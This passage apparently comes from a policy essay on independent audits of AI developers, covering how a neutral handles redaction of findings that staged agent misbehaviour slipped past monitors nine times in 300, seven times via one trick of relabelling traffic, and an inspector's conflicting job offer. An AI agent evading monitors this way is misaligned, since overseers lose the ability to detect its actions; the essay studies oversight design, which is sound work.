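The inspectors stage 300 episodes of serious misbehaviour, and the monitors miss nine, or 3 percent. Seven of the nine missed episodes used the same trick, which the inspectors tried ten times. The developer asks to remove the numbers, the description of the trick, and an internal memo in which engineers warned about the trick two months earlier.

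No ground in clause 7 covers the numbers, so they stay in the report. The security ground covers the instructions for the trick, so the neutral removes them until the developer has fixed the flaw. The report still includes the finding that seven misses had one cause. The memo can't be redacted just because it is embarrassing, but parts of it describe how the monitors work, so the neutral lets the inspectors report the warning and its date without quoting the rest.

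The developer would be unwise to hide the common cause. Without the trick, the monitors missed two of 290 episodes, or about 0.7 percent, which is consistent with the developer's claim. The overall figure of 3 percent depends heavily on how often the inspectors chose to use the trick, so readers need both rates to understand the result.

No clause can specify how much detail would help an attacker, so the neutral has to judge this with technical advice, and may get it wrong. "Seven misses had one cause" seems safe to disclose, but "the agent relabelled its traffic" might be enough for a capable attacker to work out the rest.

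### An inspector gets a job offer

At the end of the third month, a rival offers a job running its monitoring team to an inspector who has been retraining the model.

Clause 4 requires the inspector to report the talks within two working days. The neutral then suspends the inspector's access to tiers 2 and 3 while the talks continue. If the inspector accepts an offer, they leave the audit and hand in their notes, and the team loses about 21 of its 500 person-days. Another inspector then repeats a sample of the departing inspector's tests.

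The 12-month bar covers model training but not monitoring, so the inspector can probably take the job. The order omits monitoring deliberately, because the public benefits if a rival's monitoring improves. But a monitoring team may also advise on how to train a model that is easier to monitor. The neutral would compare the log of what the inspector saw with the duties of the new job, and might bar the inspector from giving that advice for a year. This inquiry is much like the one in *Deutsche Bank*.

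The bar may also be unenforceable. California, where several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that restrain people from working in their profession. If the bar failed, the developer would have to rely on the duty of secrecy, and would find it very hard to prove that an idea in the rival's next model came from the inspector's memory.
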